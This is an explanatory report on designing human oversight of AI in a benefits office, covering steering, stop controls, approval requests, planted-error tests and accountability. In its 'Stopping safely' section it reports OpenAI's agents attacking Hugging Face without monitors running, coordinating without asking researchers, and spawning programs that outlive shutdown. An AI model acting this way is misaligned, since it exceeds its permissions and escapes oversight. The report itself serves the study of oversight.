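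Researchers have used the same method on other images and on text. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model labelled an image "barbershop" because it had detected a barbershop sign that wasn't there, and deleting that concept corrected the label. *Concept Layers* (2025) describes turning down an "Economy" concept in a model that classifies reviews. The model then reclassified some negative reviews as positive, which might suit a user who doesn't mind high prices.

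*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that adding one correct concept to each image's caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on the 20 classes that a model most often got wrong. On a set of flower images, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8%. But the researchers took each concept from the correct class, so they already knew the answer and could have entered it directly. Correcting concepts is more useful when people can recognise a feature but don't know the final answer, as when a reviewer knows who lives in a household but not how the benefit rules combine.

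A true correction can also make the output worse. Suppose the monthly income limit is $2,000 for someone who lives alone and $2,600 for a couple. A couple earning $2,400 qualifies, but the software gets both their income and their household wrong:

| | Income | Household | Limit | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | $1,900 | Lives alone | $2,000 | Pay (right) |
| After correcting the income | $2,400 | Lives alone | $2,000 | Refuse (wrong) |
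| After correcting both | $2,400 | Couple | $2,600 | Pay (right) |

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measure this kind of harm across many cases:

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

R(∅) is the model's average error before any correction, and R(S) is its average error after someone sets the concepts in the group S to their true values. If η(S) is above zero, the corrections increased the average error. Verghese and colleagues focus on corrections to only some of the concepts, because a model may have hundreds and few people will check them all.

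The risk grows when the named concepts leave out something relevant. The model may then encode extra information in the concepts' values, which researchers call leakage. A reviewer who changes "lives alone" from 0.7 to 1 deletes that information. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that human edits can reduce a leaky model's accuracy for this reason.

Earlier work proposed two conditions under which leakage should be harmless, but Verghese and colleagues prove that corrections can do any amount of harm even when one condition holds exactly and the other almost holds. Training a model to perform well when people correct every concept didn't reliably help when they corrected only some. Partial corrections became much safer with an added penalty for each further correction that increased the error, and the model's accuracy didn't fall. An office that wants to offer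 this control should first test single corrections on past claims where it knows the right decision.

People also have to find the right concept to change. *Chat-CBM* (2025) calls direct editing nearly infeasible in models that use hundreds or thousands of automatically discovered concepts. In an expert study in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), about half of the changes corrected errors and the rest adjusted features. People made fewer changes over time, which the study attributes to their growing understanding of the model. Experimenting with changes therefore seems useful for training reviewers, but a reviewer with 86 seconds per claim doesn't have time to do it on each one.

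### Steering a model's internal state

Activation steering doesn't require a model with named concepts. Developers find a direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to a behaviour, often by comparing prompts that express the behaviour with prompts that suppress it. They then add that direction as the model generates text:

new state = old state + α × n × v

Here v is the direction, α sets the strength and n scales the change to suit the layer. For example, developers can make a model more concise by increasing α, without retraining it. The August 2026 proposal to make human involvement a design objective suggests steering models towards behaviour that promotes human choice.

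It's hard to change only one of a model's behaviours. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested 67 behaviours in three open-weight models. Steering one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for steering in a random direction.

Some of these effects are hard to predict. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A benefits office that wanted its software to admit doubt could therefore get less thorough answers. Developers sometimes predict whether two steering directions will interfere by checking how similar they are, but similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. Ong and colleagues developed a better method that needs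 only unsteered text. When it flagged a major side effect, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would get stronger or weaker 68% to 78% of the time. This is accurate enough to help developers decide what to test, but they still need to run the tests.

A written instruction often works better. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, including prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. No form of activation steering expressed the intended concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. These are some of their results for the smaller model, on scales from 0 to 2:

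| Method | Gain in the intended concept, English | Gain, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR (steering) | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| HyperSteer (steering) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

A-PSR, which varies the strength of steering from word to word, increased the intended concept by about a third more than prompting did, but its answers lost over four times as much relevance to the user's request. HyperSteer's effect on the concept carried over to other languages, but its loss of relevance doubled. An office that tested only the intended effect would miss these losses of relevance.

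Both studies used fairly small models, so larger ones might respond differently. Yang and colleagues also weighted 11 kinds of side effect equally, though an office might care much more about some than others. Steering can still be useful when developers need a stronger effect or want to adjust it gradually. A prompt seems the better place to start for most organisations, partly because staff can read it and argue about it.

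### Stopping safely

When the benefits office stops its software, it should keep making approved payments, hold unsent letters and send new claims to caseworkers. Even at eight minutes a claim, the four reviewers could decide only 180 of the day's 1,000 claims. The backlog would grow by 820 a day, and a supervisor who knows this will hesitate to stop the system.

A stop is easier to use when it covers only part of the system. If only claims with quarterly income cause problems, and there are 50 a day, the reviewers could decide those in 400 minutes while the software handles the rest. The stop control also has to cut off an agent's access to the systems it can change, because the agent may have started other programs that keep running after one is closed.

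Someone also has to know that the system needs stopping. MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises the public account of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Monitors that read the agents' chains of thought would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but the monitors weren't running during the evaluations. That would probably have given people enough time to intervene.

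The agents didn't ask for guidance either. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) relays the journalist Ezra Klein's observation that the agents coordinated on an internal message board without ever checking whether the researchers wanted them to. Klein's remark comes from an interview rather than an investigation, but it identifies a serious weakness in any arrangement that relies on agents to ask for help.

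### How an agent should ask for direction

Developers can require an agent to ask for human approval instead of letting it choose when to ask. In Cheng and Cheng's design, an agent that reaches a specified kind of decision must send a request with the state of the task, its proposed action, its confidence and any relevant limits. A separate service contacts someone by text message if the decision is urgent, or by email if it can wait. The person can approve, reject or defer the action. The organization using the agent also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. An agent that proposes to refuse a claim should keep waiting, whereas a moving robot should usually stop.

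The form of the question affects how much control the person gets. Suppose an agent is updating 200 claimants' addresses and finds that 12 of them have two addresses. It could ask whether to use the newer address, which it recommends, or the older one. The caseworker could answer in seconds, but if she knows that some of the 12 are in hospital and want their letters to go to a relative, neither option lets her say so.

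The August 2026 proposal favors written answers to open questions, with good reason. But open questions take longer to answer, and a busy caseworker may just tell the agent to do whatever it thinks best. Multiple choice works well when the options are limited. In other cases, the agent could list the options and their consequences, leave room for a different answer, and give its recommendation only after the caseworker has replied.

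The agent can set the 12 claimants aside, update the other 188 and then ask about all 12 together. But it should ask immediately if a question affects the rest of the work, such as whether to include closed claims, or if the next step is irreversible. When it batches questions, the caseworker must be able to answer differently for different claimants.

### Making people pause

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should deliberately slow some decisions down, because people tend to approve routine requests without much thought. The benefits office might use the pause points they propose as follows:

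| Pause point | In the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Pre-commitment | The reviewer records her own decision before she sees the software's |
| Delay and choice | She decides whether and when to see the software's proposal |
| Reasoning probe | Before a refusal, the screen asks what evidence would change her mind |
| Action gating | The agent can't close a claim until she has verified the reason and seen the alternatives |

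They combine these with measures that save the reviewer's attention. Software can check things that require no judgment, such as whether a form is complete, and the screen can direct her to what matters most. She can then spend more of her time on the decisions that need her judgment.

Even short pauses take up a lot of time when they apply to every claim. A 30-second probe on all 1,000 claims would use 500 of the reviewers' 1,440 minutes. Limiting it to the 20 refusals that could do the most harm would reduce that to ten minutes. Pre-commitment takes longer because the reviewer has to work through the file unaided. At eight minutes each, 20 claims would take 160 minutes, but the office would get judgments that the software's proposals hadn't influenced.

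The main objection is that people will switch off safeguards that slow them down. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance, and many Claude Code users have turned off at least some permission prompts. A safeguard that nobody uses may be worse than none if managers still count on it. Companies that add these safeguards could also lose customers to competitors that don't.

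This objection is strong against frequent interruptions, especially when most of them concern harmless actions, but weaker against a few pauses before decisions that could do serious harm. It also matters who bears the risk. People working on their own files can reasonably accept more risk in exchange for speed, but benefits reviewers shouldn't be able to turn off the checks on refusals, because claimants would suffer from the mistakes.

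Reviewers can get through a compulsory pause without thinking, for example by typing the same few words into every reasoning probe. Mitchell and colleagues also haven't tested how well their proposals work together. The office could start by using a probe on a randomly chosen half of its high-stakes refusals. If reviewers catch no more errors with the probe than without it, the office should drop it so that they have more time to read files.

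## Testing whether reviewers catch errors and keeping them able to

To find out whether a reasoning probe helps, the benefits office has to know how many errors its reviewers miss with and without it, but ordinary records show only the errors that somebody caught. The EU's AI Act calls for effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes tests for it ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that the office has four trained reviewers who are allowed to overrule the software. To learn whether those reviewers stop wrong proposals, the office has to give them some deliberately.

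### Planting errors

Many airports test their baggage screeners with software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. They do this because real bombs and guns almost never turn up in luggage, and people who rarely see a target become less likely to report one. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that this gives screeners regular feedback and lets the airport measure how many threats each screener finds. At many airports, EU rules require screeners with a low score to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Screeners at the airport in the study found 88% of the inserted threats.

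The images have to look real, because screeners who learn to spot unrealistic ones can score well without getting better at finding weapons. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that about a third had a visual flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. When the software put the threat inside a packed bag, only 8% of the images looked wrong.

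The benefits office should likewise hide its test errors in full, ordinary files. It is best to base them on mistakes the software has made, which the office can collect from appeals and random checks. For example, it could take a closed claim with a known answer, change the software's reading so that a quarterly income is treated as monthly, and let the software write the rest of the proposal. The award, explanation and letter would then all be consistent with the mistake, as they would be in a real case.

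The office should also plant omissions, such as a proposal that ignores a letter about a lost job. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. Seven of the errors got past every system, and all seven were pieces of information he had deleted. People may miss different errors than AI systems do, but a missing fact is plausibly harder for them to notice too. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) also planted errors, graded from subtle to blatant, and most systems caught more of the blatant ones. If the office doesn't grade its errors in a similar way, it could raise its catch rate just by planting easier ones.

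Five planted claims a day would give the office 100 results in 20 working days. They would take about seven minutes a day to review at 86 seconds each, or 40 minutes at eight minutes each. If reviewers look at every claim, the planted ones would raise the share of wrong proposals only from 3% to about 3.5%. Reviewers who see errors often will probably look harder, so a test with many more errors could make them seem better than they are. The planted claims should arrive at random times, including late in the day.

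A planted error must never affect a real family. It's safest to use invented claimants, with a marker that blocks payments and letters but doesn't appear on the reviewer's screen. The office should test the block before involving reviewers. It also has to keep planted claims out of the software's training data and the office's error statistics. Someone outside the review team should hold the list of planted claims, and reviewers should know that tests happen but not which claims are planted. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists a version of this called "mystery shopping" as an option to consider. In it, an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

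### Reading the catch rate

If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%. It's also 60% if they catch 60 of 100, but the larger test says much more about how they would do in the long run. The Wilson formula gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of planted errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

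| Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Of 30 wrong proposals a day, how many go out |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 39–78% | 7 to 18 |
| 60 of 100 | 50–69% | 9 to 15 |

A manager could use the smaller test to argue either that review works well or that it barely works. Even the larger test is too small to judge one reviewer, because each of the four would see only about 25 of the 100 errors. Catching 15 of 25 gives an interval of 41–77%.

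The average can also hide a type of error that reviewers miss. Reviewers who caught 60 of 100 errors might have caught 60 of the 75 obvious ones and none of the 25 that involved quarterly income. Retraining the reviewer with the lowest score wouldn't fix that. The office would have to change what the screen shows or send every claim with quarterly income to a caseworker. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) suggests setting thresholds at which the machine must defer, and the office could set them separately for each type of claim.

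A high catch rate isn't always good, since a reviewer who rejected every proposal would catch every error. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* uses signal detection theory, which counts false alarms as well as hits and misses. One common measure is:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

In this formula, z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that someone is better at telling wrong proposals from sound ones, however suspicious they are in general. Suppose two reviewers each see 250 proposals a day:

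| | Catch rate | Sound proposals overturned | d′ | Errors caught a day | Sound proposals spoiled a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 60% | 2% | 2.3 | 4 or 5 | About 5 |
| Reviewer B | 80% | 15% | 1.9 | 6 | About 36 |

Reviewer B catches more errors because she rejects more proposals overall, both flawed and sound. To measure this, the office has to include some proposals it knows are sound in its tests.

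### Why agreement rates prove nothing

Many organisations don't plant errors and instead measure how often reviewers overrule the system. If one team overturns exactly the 30 wrong proposals out of 1,000 and another overturns 30 at random, both agree with the software 97% of the time. But the first team sends out no wrong decisions, while the second sends out about 58, because it misses about 29 of the software's errors and overturns about 29 sound proposals.

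The ICO expects organisations to log each override and the reason for it. The log is useful if someone checks samples of both the overrides and the approvals. A sudden change in the override rate is also worth investigating, but the rate alone can't show whether the software or the reviewers have changed.

### Comparing the pair with each alone

To learn whether it needs both people and software, the office has to compare the results of caseworkers alone, the software alone, and the two together on the same claims, because even a good catch rate doesn't show this.

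Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, did this across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They describe two results from one research team, which used the same kind of interface and an equally accurate AI for both tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
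| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

For the hotel reviews, the people made the AI's results worse. Comparing the pair only with people working alone would hide this, because the pair did better than people alone on both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain why the pair did so well with the birds.

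Results from different tasks were combined using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores vary. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07). Compared with that better performer, the combination did better when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46) and worse when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). Losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as benefits reviewers do. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference overall.

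Most of those experiments predated widespread use of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative systems, using AI agents to find studies and extract the numbers:

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Results compared with people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Average difference from people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
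| Results compared with the better of the two | 370 | 171 |
| Average difference from the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The new analysis supports the old one's main finding, using almost entirely different studies. Unlike the old one, it found that explanations went with larger gains over people working alone. Human-AI pairs also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. These are correlations, and the experiments varied widely. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage, so the AI agents may have made errors that nobody found. Fewer than a tenth of the 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether adding the person helped.

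Experimental design may make people look worse than they could be. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. The typical study gave people one session with about 30 cases and never told them whether they had been right. In the few studies that did give feedback, human–AI pairs did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12), while pairs without feedback did slightly worse (−0.17). The gap was larger where people also saw explanations, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. This may partly explain why trials of explanations disagree so much, since people can't learn which explanations to trust if they never find out which answers were wrong. However, no study in the set varied feedback at random, and the estimates are uncertain enough that the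 overall difference could be zero.

How much a reviewer can add also depends on whether she and the software make the same mistakes, as *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues about doctors and language models. Suppose caseworkers working alone get 4% of claims wrong. If their errors are unrelated to the software's, they would get only about one of the 30 claims the software got wrong wrong too, and could in principle correct the other 29. If both struggle with claims from separated couples who share a home, caseworkers might get 20 of those 30 wrong, and even an attentive reviewer could correct only ten.

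*Keeping an Eye on AI* treats doing better than both as the hardest of three goals for oversight, the others being to take over when the AI fails and to detect its errors. An office might reasonably accept slightly lower average accuracy if its reviewers reliably stopped the few mistakes that could make a family homeless, but it should then measure how often they stop them.

### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

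Average accuracy is a poor guide to what happens when a working system fails. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November. Their 48 participants, whom they call physicians, were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced doctors.

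Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, half of them abnormal, and classified each as normal or abnormal. An AI system gave its own classification, and the researchers told participants it had been 96% accurate in validation. But they had edited its answers so that it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

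Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the sound. The other half classified each sound unaided, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers expected the second arrangement to help. It is a form of "cognitive forcing", techniques that make people think before they accept a suggestion.

In the first block, participants with AI help got 81.5% right, which was worse than the AI alone. By the last block, their score had fallen to 58.3%. From the second block onwards, they did better than the failing AI but worse than people's unaided answers, which didn't get significantly less accurate during the trial. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants' wrong answers there, about 42% of the total, all matched the AI's.

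Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes. Trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, and participants' confidence in their own answers fell by about as much. In the group that answered first, confidence dropped even in the unaided answers, although those were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% made people doubt themselves instead of the AI.

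The trial's blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the final result. The design also doesn't separate the effect of the wrong answers from that of the mismatched displays. Participants had no patient to examine, and real systems seldom fail so quickly or completely. However, a gradual failure might be even harder to notice, and doctors in a busy clinic have more to distract them.

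The researchers propose that oversight succeeds if a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone or no worse than people alone. That seems too lenient, because in the last block participants met the first condition merely by beating an AI that got everything wrong. An office should require its reviewers to do no worse than they would unaided and also to improve on the software while it's working normally.

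The trial also suggests that offices shouldn't rely on individual reviewers to notice a general decline in the software's accuracy. If the benefits software's error rate doubled, each reviewer would see 15 wrong proposals among 250 instead of seven or eight, and would notice the difference only if she was catching most of them. Schlicker and colleagues point out that hospitals and developers can track patterns across many cases, which a doctor treating one patient can't do.

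### Why forming a view first didn't help

The group that answered first did no better overall than the group that saw the AI's answer first, and in the last block it did worse, with 52.1% right compared with 64.6%. With two possible answers, 52% is about what people would get by guessing. Each group had only 24 people and each block only ten sounds, so this is weak evidence that answering first does harm. But answering first clearly didn't help in the last block, where people most needed help.

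An earlier and more encouraging study, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), found that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI. But *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites another disappointing result besides the heart-sound trial, a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students.

Part of the difference may come from what researchers measure. Over-reliance concerns only the cases where the AI is wrong, while diagnostic performance covers all of them. Suppose the software is right about 80 of 100 claims:

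| | Right proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without cognitive forcing | 76 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 82 |
| With cognitive forcing | 70 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 82 |

Over-reliance falls from 70% to 40%, but reviewers also reject six more sound proposals, so the number of correct decisions stays the same. In a benefits office where only 3% of proposals are wrong, extra scepticism could easily make the results worse.

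That can't explain the last block of the heart-sound trial, where rejecting the AI's answer was always right. The order of events may matter more there. Participants recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then revise it. Someone who is unsure of her answer and believes that the AI is 96% accurate has a good reason to switch. Participants also don't seem to have been told whether they were right, so they had no way to learn that their first answers had become more reliable than the AI's. An experiment would have to vary these features separately to show which matters.

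The benefits office could keep the independent judgment but send the claim to a second reviewer whenever the first reviewer's decision differs from the software's proposal. The second reviewer would see both without knowing which came from the software. This would take more time, but it would stop the first reviewer from quietly giving up a correct answer.

### Whether reviewers lose the skill

A reviewer can fail a planted-error test because she wasn't paying attention or because she no longer knows how to judge whether a claim is correct. Lisanne Bainbridge warned of both problems in 1983, when she described operators' fading awareness and skill as an "irony of automation". Mitchell and colleagues argue that her warning applies to AI agents too. Bainbridge didn't test the effect in an experiment, so later research has to measure its size.

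The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious areas. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the study included only procedures done without AI, in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before and 22.4% of the 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

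That would be a worrying loss after three months, but this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed too. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. The mix of patients also matters. In figures reported by HMP Global Learning Network, being 60 or older and being male were both more strongly associated with finding an adenoma than AI exposure was. The researchers adjusted for such differences and still found an association with AI, but they couldn't adjust for everything that might affect which patients had a colonoscopy without AI.

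A Norwegian trial, which ran from November 2021 to June 2025, followed doctors after they had stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. They recorded how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
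|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the tool. With adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after using AI than before.

This doesn't refute the Polish study, because the plausible range for the experienced doctors still includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The two studies also measured different things, and some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did fewer than 20 procedures in the last phase. Together, the studies make it reasonable to watch for a loss of skill but not to assume that one will occur within months.

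A new caseworker may never develop the skill at all. Mitchell and colleagues worry most about people who use AI while they are still learning a job, because they get less practice at the reasoning they will later need to oversee the AI. In the Norwegian study, the researchers had expected the benefit of AI to last after its removal, but they found no significant lasting improvement among less experienced doctors.

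Reviewers can also stop using a skill they still have. Spatola describes his own research in which AI that gave direct answers was associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave bad advice, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. He argues that agencies should test whether people can detect failures after repeated exposure, not only when they start. The benefits office should keep planting errors after the first month, because catch rates may be highest while the software is new and reviewers don't yet trust it.

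### Keeping reviewers able

Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their knowledge of the work. Other sources add manageable caseloads and feedback. Most of the evidence for these remedies is indirect:

| Remedy | In the benefits office | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Reviewers take turns at checking proposals, handling appeals and deciding claims themselves | Mitchell and colleagues propose it but don't test it |
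| Unaided practice | Reviewers decide some claims before seeing the software's proposal | Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss after returning to unaided work, but the trial didn't compare practice with no practice |
| Workload limits | A cap on the number of claims per reviewer, with breaks | The ICO expects manageable caseloads; Claude Code testers missed more dangerous commands late in a session, but that study didn't try a limit |
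| Feedback | Reviewers learn soon afterwards whether they caught a planted error | Studies with feedback had somewhat better results, but none varied it at random |

A reviewer who rotates to appeals for a month will be more alert when she returns, but she may have missed a change in the software or the rules. A short session on recent mistakes would help, and the office could use the planted errors to check whether it had worked.

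Unaided practice need not take extra time. The office already sets aside 20 of its 180 careful reviews each day for claims chosen at random. If reviewers decided those 20 before seeing the software's proposals, each would practise on five claims a day. A senior caseworker could settle the cases where the reviewer and the software disagreed and check some of those where they agreed. Over a few months, the office could also estimate how accurate its caseworkers are alone, which it needs for the comparison with the software. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making people judge cases independently may preserve their skills, even though it didn't improve their decisions in the trial.

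The office could test a remedy by alternating periods with and without it and comparing the catch rates. It would have to plant about 360 errors under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70%. At five errors a day, that would take about seven months in total. With only four reviewers, one person's illness or resignation could still distort the result. Several offices that use the same software could get a better answer sooner by planting the same errors and choosing at random which offices try the remedy first.

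## Settling who answers when something goes wrong

The family wins its appeal ten weeks after the benefits office wrongly refused its claim, but the office doesn't yet know who should answer for the error. A reviewer approved the refusal, so she is the easiest person to name. To find out whether she deserves the blame, the office has to work backwards from the error and ask who could have prevented it at each stage and what they knew at the time.

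### Tracing one wrongful refusal

The software treated the family's quarterly income as monthly, and the reviewer had 86 seconds and no view of the income record.

| Who | What would have prevented the refusal | Records that would show whether they could have done it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Checking the income record | What her screen displayed, whether she could open the file, how long she spent |
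| Operations manager | Putting the record on the screen, or allowing more time | Daily targets, staffing plans, results of planted errors, reviewers' complaints |
| Head of the office, for the deployer | Keeping claims with quarterly income away from the software | Error rates for each type of record, the developer's warnings, the signed release decision |
| Developer | Correcting the fault, or warning the office about it | Software versions, test data, the list of known faults, dates of notices to customers |

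Responsibility could fall on different people depending on what these records show. If the developer knew about the fault and kept quiet, it should answer for most of the harm. If it warned the office and the head released the system anyway, the head should. If the income record was one click away and the reviewer had eight minutes, much of the blame is hers.

The office can also estimate how much the missing record mattered. Suppose it plants test claims with the same mistake, and reviewers catch 10% when the screen hides the income record and 70% when it shows it. Of 100 such refusals, 90 would go out with the record hidden and 30 with it displayed. Showing the record would therefore have stopped about two-thirds of the refusals that went out, so it is more likely than not that it would have stopped this family's refusal.

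Offices usually have better records of what reviewers did than of what managers told them to do, because software logs every approval, while a manager may set a target in a meeting. Investigators who rely on the logs will therefore tend to trace a failure to the reviewer. In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019), a system compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and issued debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review because managers had set volume targets. In Poland, advisers at public employment offices could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this, which records of the advisers' decisions alone would not have shown.

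*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies that an organisational chart doesn't prove that oversight took place. They need to record the reviewer's name, what she had authority to decide, what should have triggered an intervention, where she could escalate the case, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The benefits office should also record the targets and instructions her managers gave her. It should keep the version of the software that handled the claim, so that someone can correct the income figure, run the claim again and see whether the proposal changes.

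### Measuring a person's influence

Records show what each person did, but not how much a reviewer usually affects the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of this causal responsibility:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action that finally takes effect. Y₁ to Yₘ are the pieces of information the automation collects, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The numerator is the uncertainty about Z that remains once all the Y values are known, and the denominator is the total uncertainty about Z. The ratio runs from 0, when the automation completely determines the final action, to 1, when the final action is independent of the automation.

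Suppose the benefits software proposes payment for half of all claims and refusal for the other half, so the total uncertainty is one bit. A reviewer who always agrees leaves no uncertainty once the proposal is known, and she scores 0. If she instead reverses 10% of proposals at random, in both directions, the remaining uncertainty is:

−(0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits

She therefore scores about 0.47. The score seems a much poorer measure of good work when she is compared with other reviewers. The table is based on the assumption that the software gets 30 of 1,000 claims wrong, with 15 wrongly paid and 15 wrongly refused.

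| What the reviewer does | ResQu score | Wrong decisions per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with every proposal | 0 | 30 |
| Reverses exactly the 30 wrong proposals | 0.19 | 0 |
| Reverses 10% at random | 0.47 | 124 |
| Ignores the software and tosses a coin | 1 | 500 |
| Reverses every proposal | 0 | 970 |

The perfect reviewer scores less than half as much as the one who reverses claims at random, so an office that rewarded high scores would be rewarding unpredictability. The perfect reviewer's score could be even lower, because the full formula also includes the software's inputs and analysis, which might predict some of her corrections. The reviewer who reverses everything scores 0 because anyone who knows the proposal can predict the decision.

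Douer and Meyer intended the measure mainly for comparing designs. They apply it to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with a human operator making the final decision on whether to engage. They assume that the operator is rational and knows how accurate the machine is, and they describe accuracy with d′, which measures how well the operator or machine tells targets from non-targets. The operator's share of causal responsibility falls below 20% when the machine's d′ is more than twice the operator's, and is close to zero when it is more than three times the operator's.

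A person can have the last word on every decision and still hardly affect the results. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading, which seems right. But the operator in their example has little effect on the results because she sensibly relies on a better machine, which doesn't mean she lacks power. An operator who prevents one disastrous attack in a thousand has little influence on average but may still be worth having.

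The operator's share of the responsibility rises when her priorities differ from the designers'. If the machine is three times as sensitive as she is, her share is under 10% when she and the designers set similar thresholds for engaging, but 40% to 50% when their thresholds differ more than tenfold. An operator who worries much more about civilian casualties than the designers did will follow the machine less often, even though it is more sensitive than she is.

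In this model, a person who must approve each engagement and one who can only veto it may get the same score, because the information flows in the same way. This holds only if the person always makes a decision. If she is ill or too slow, an engagement that needs her approval does not happen, while one she can only veto goes ahead. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model leaves out time. It also assumes stable behaviour, so an office would have to recalculate the score as reviewers learned or grew tired.

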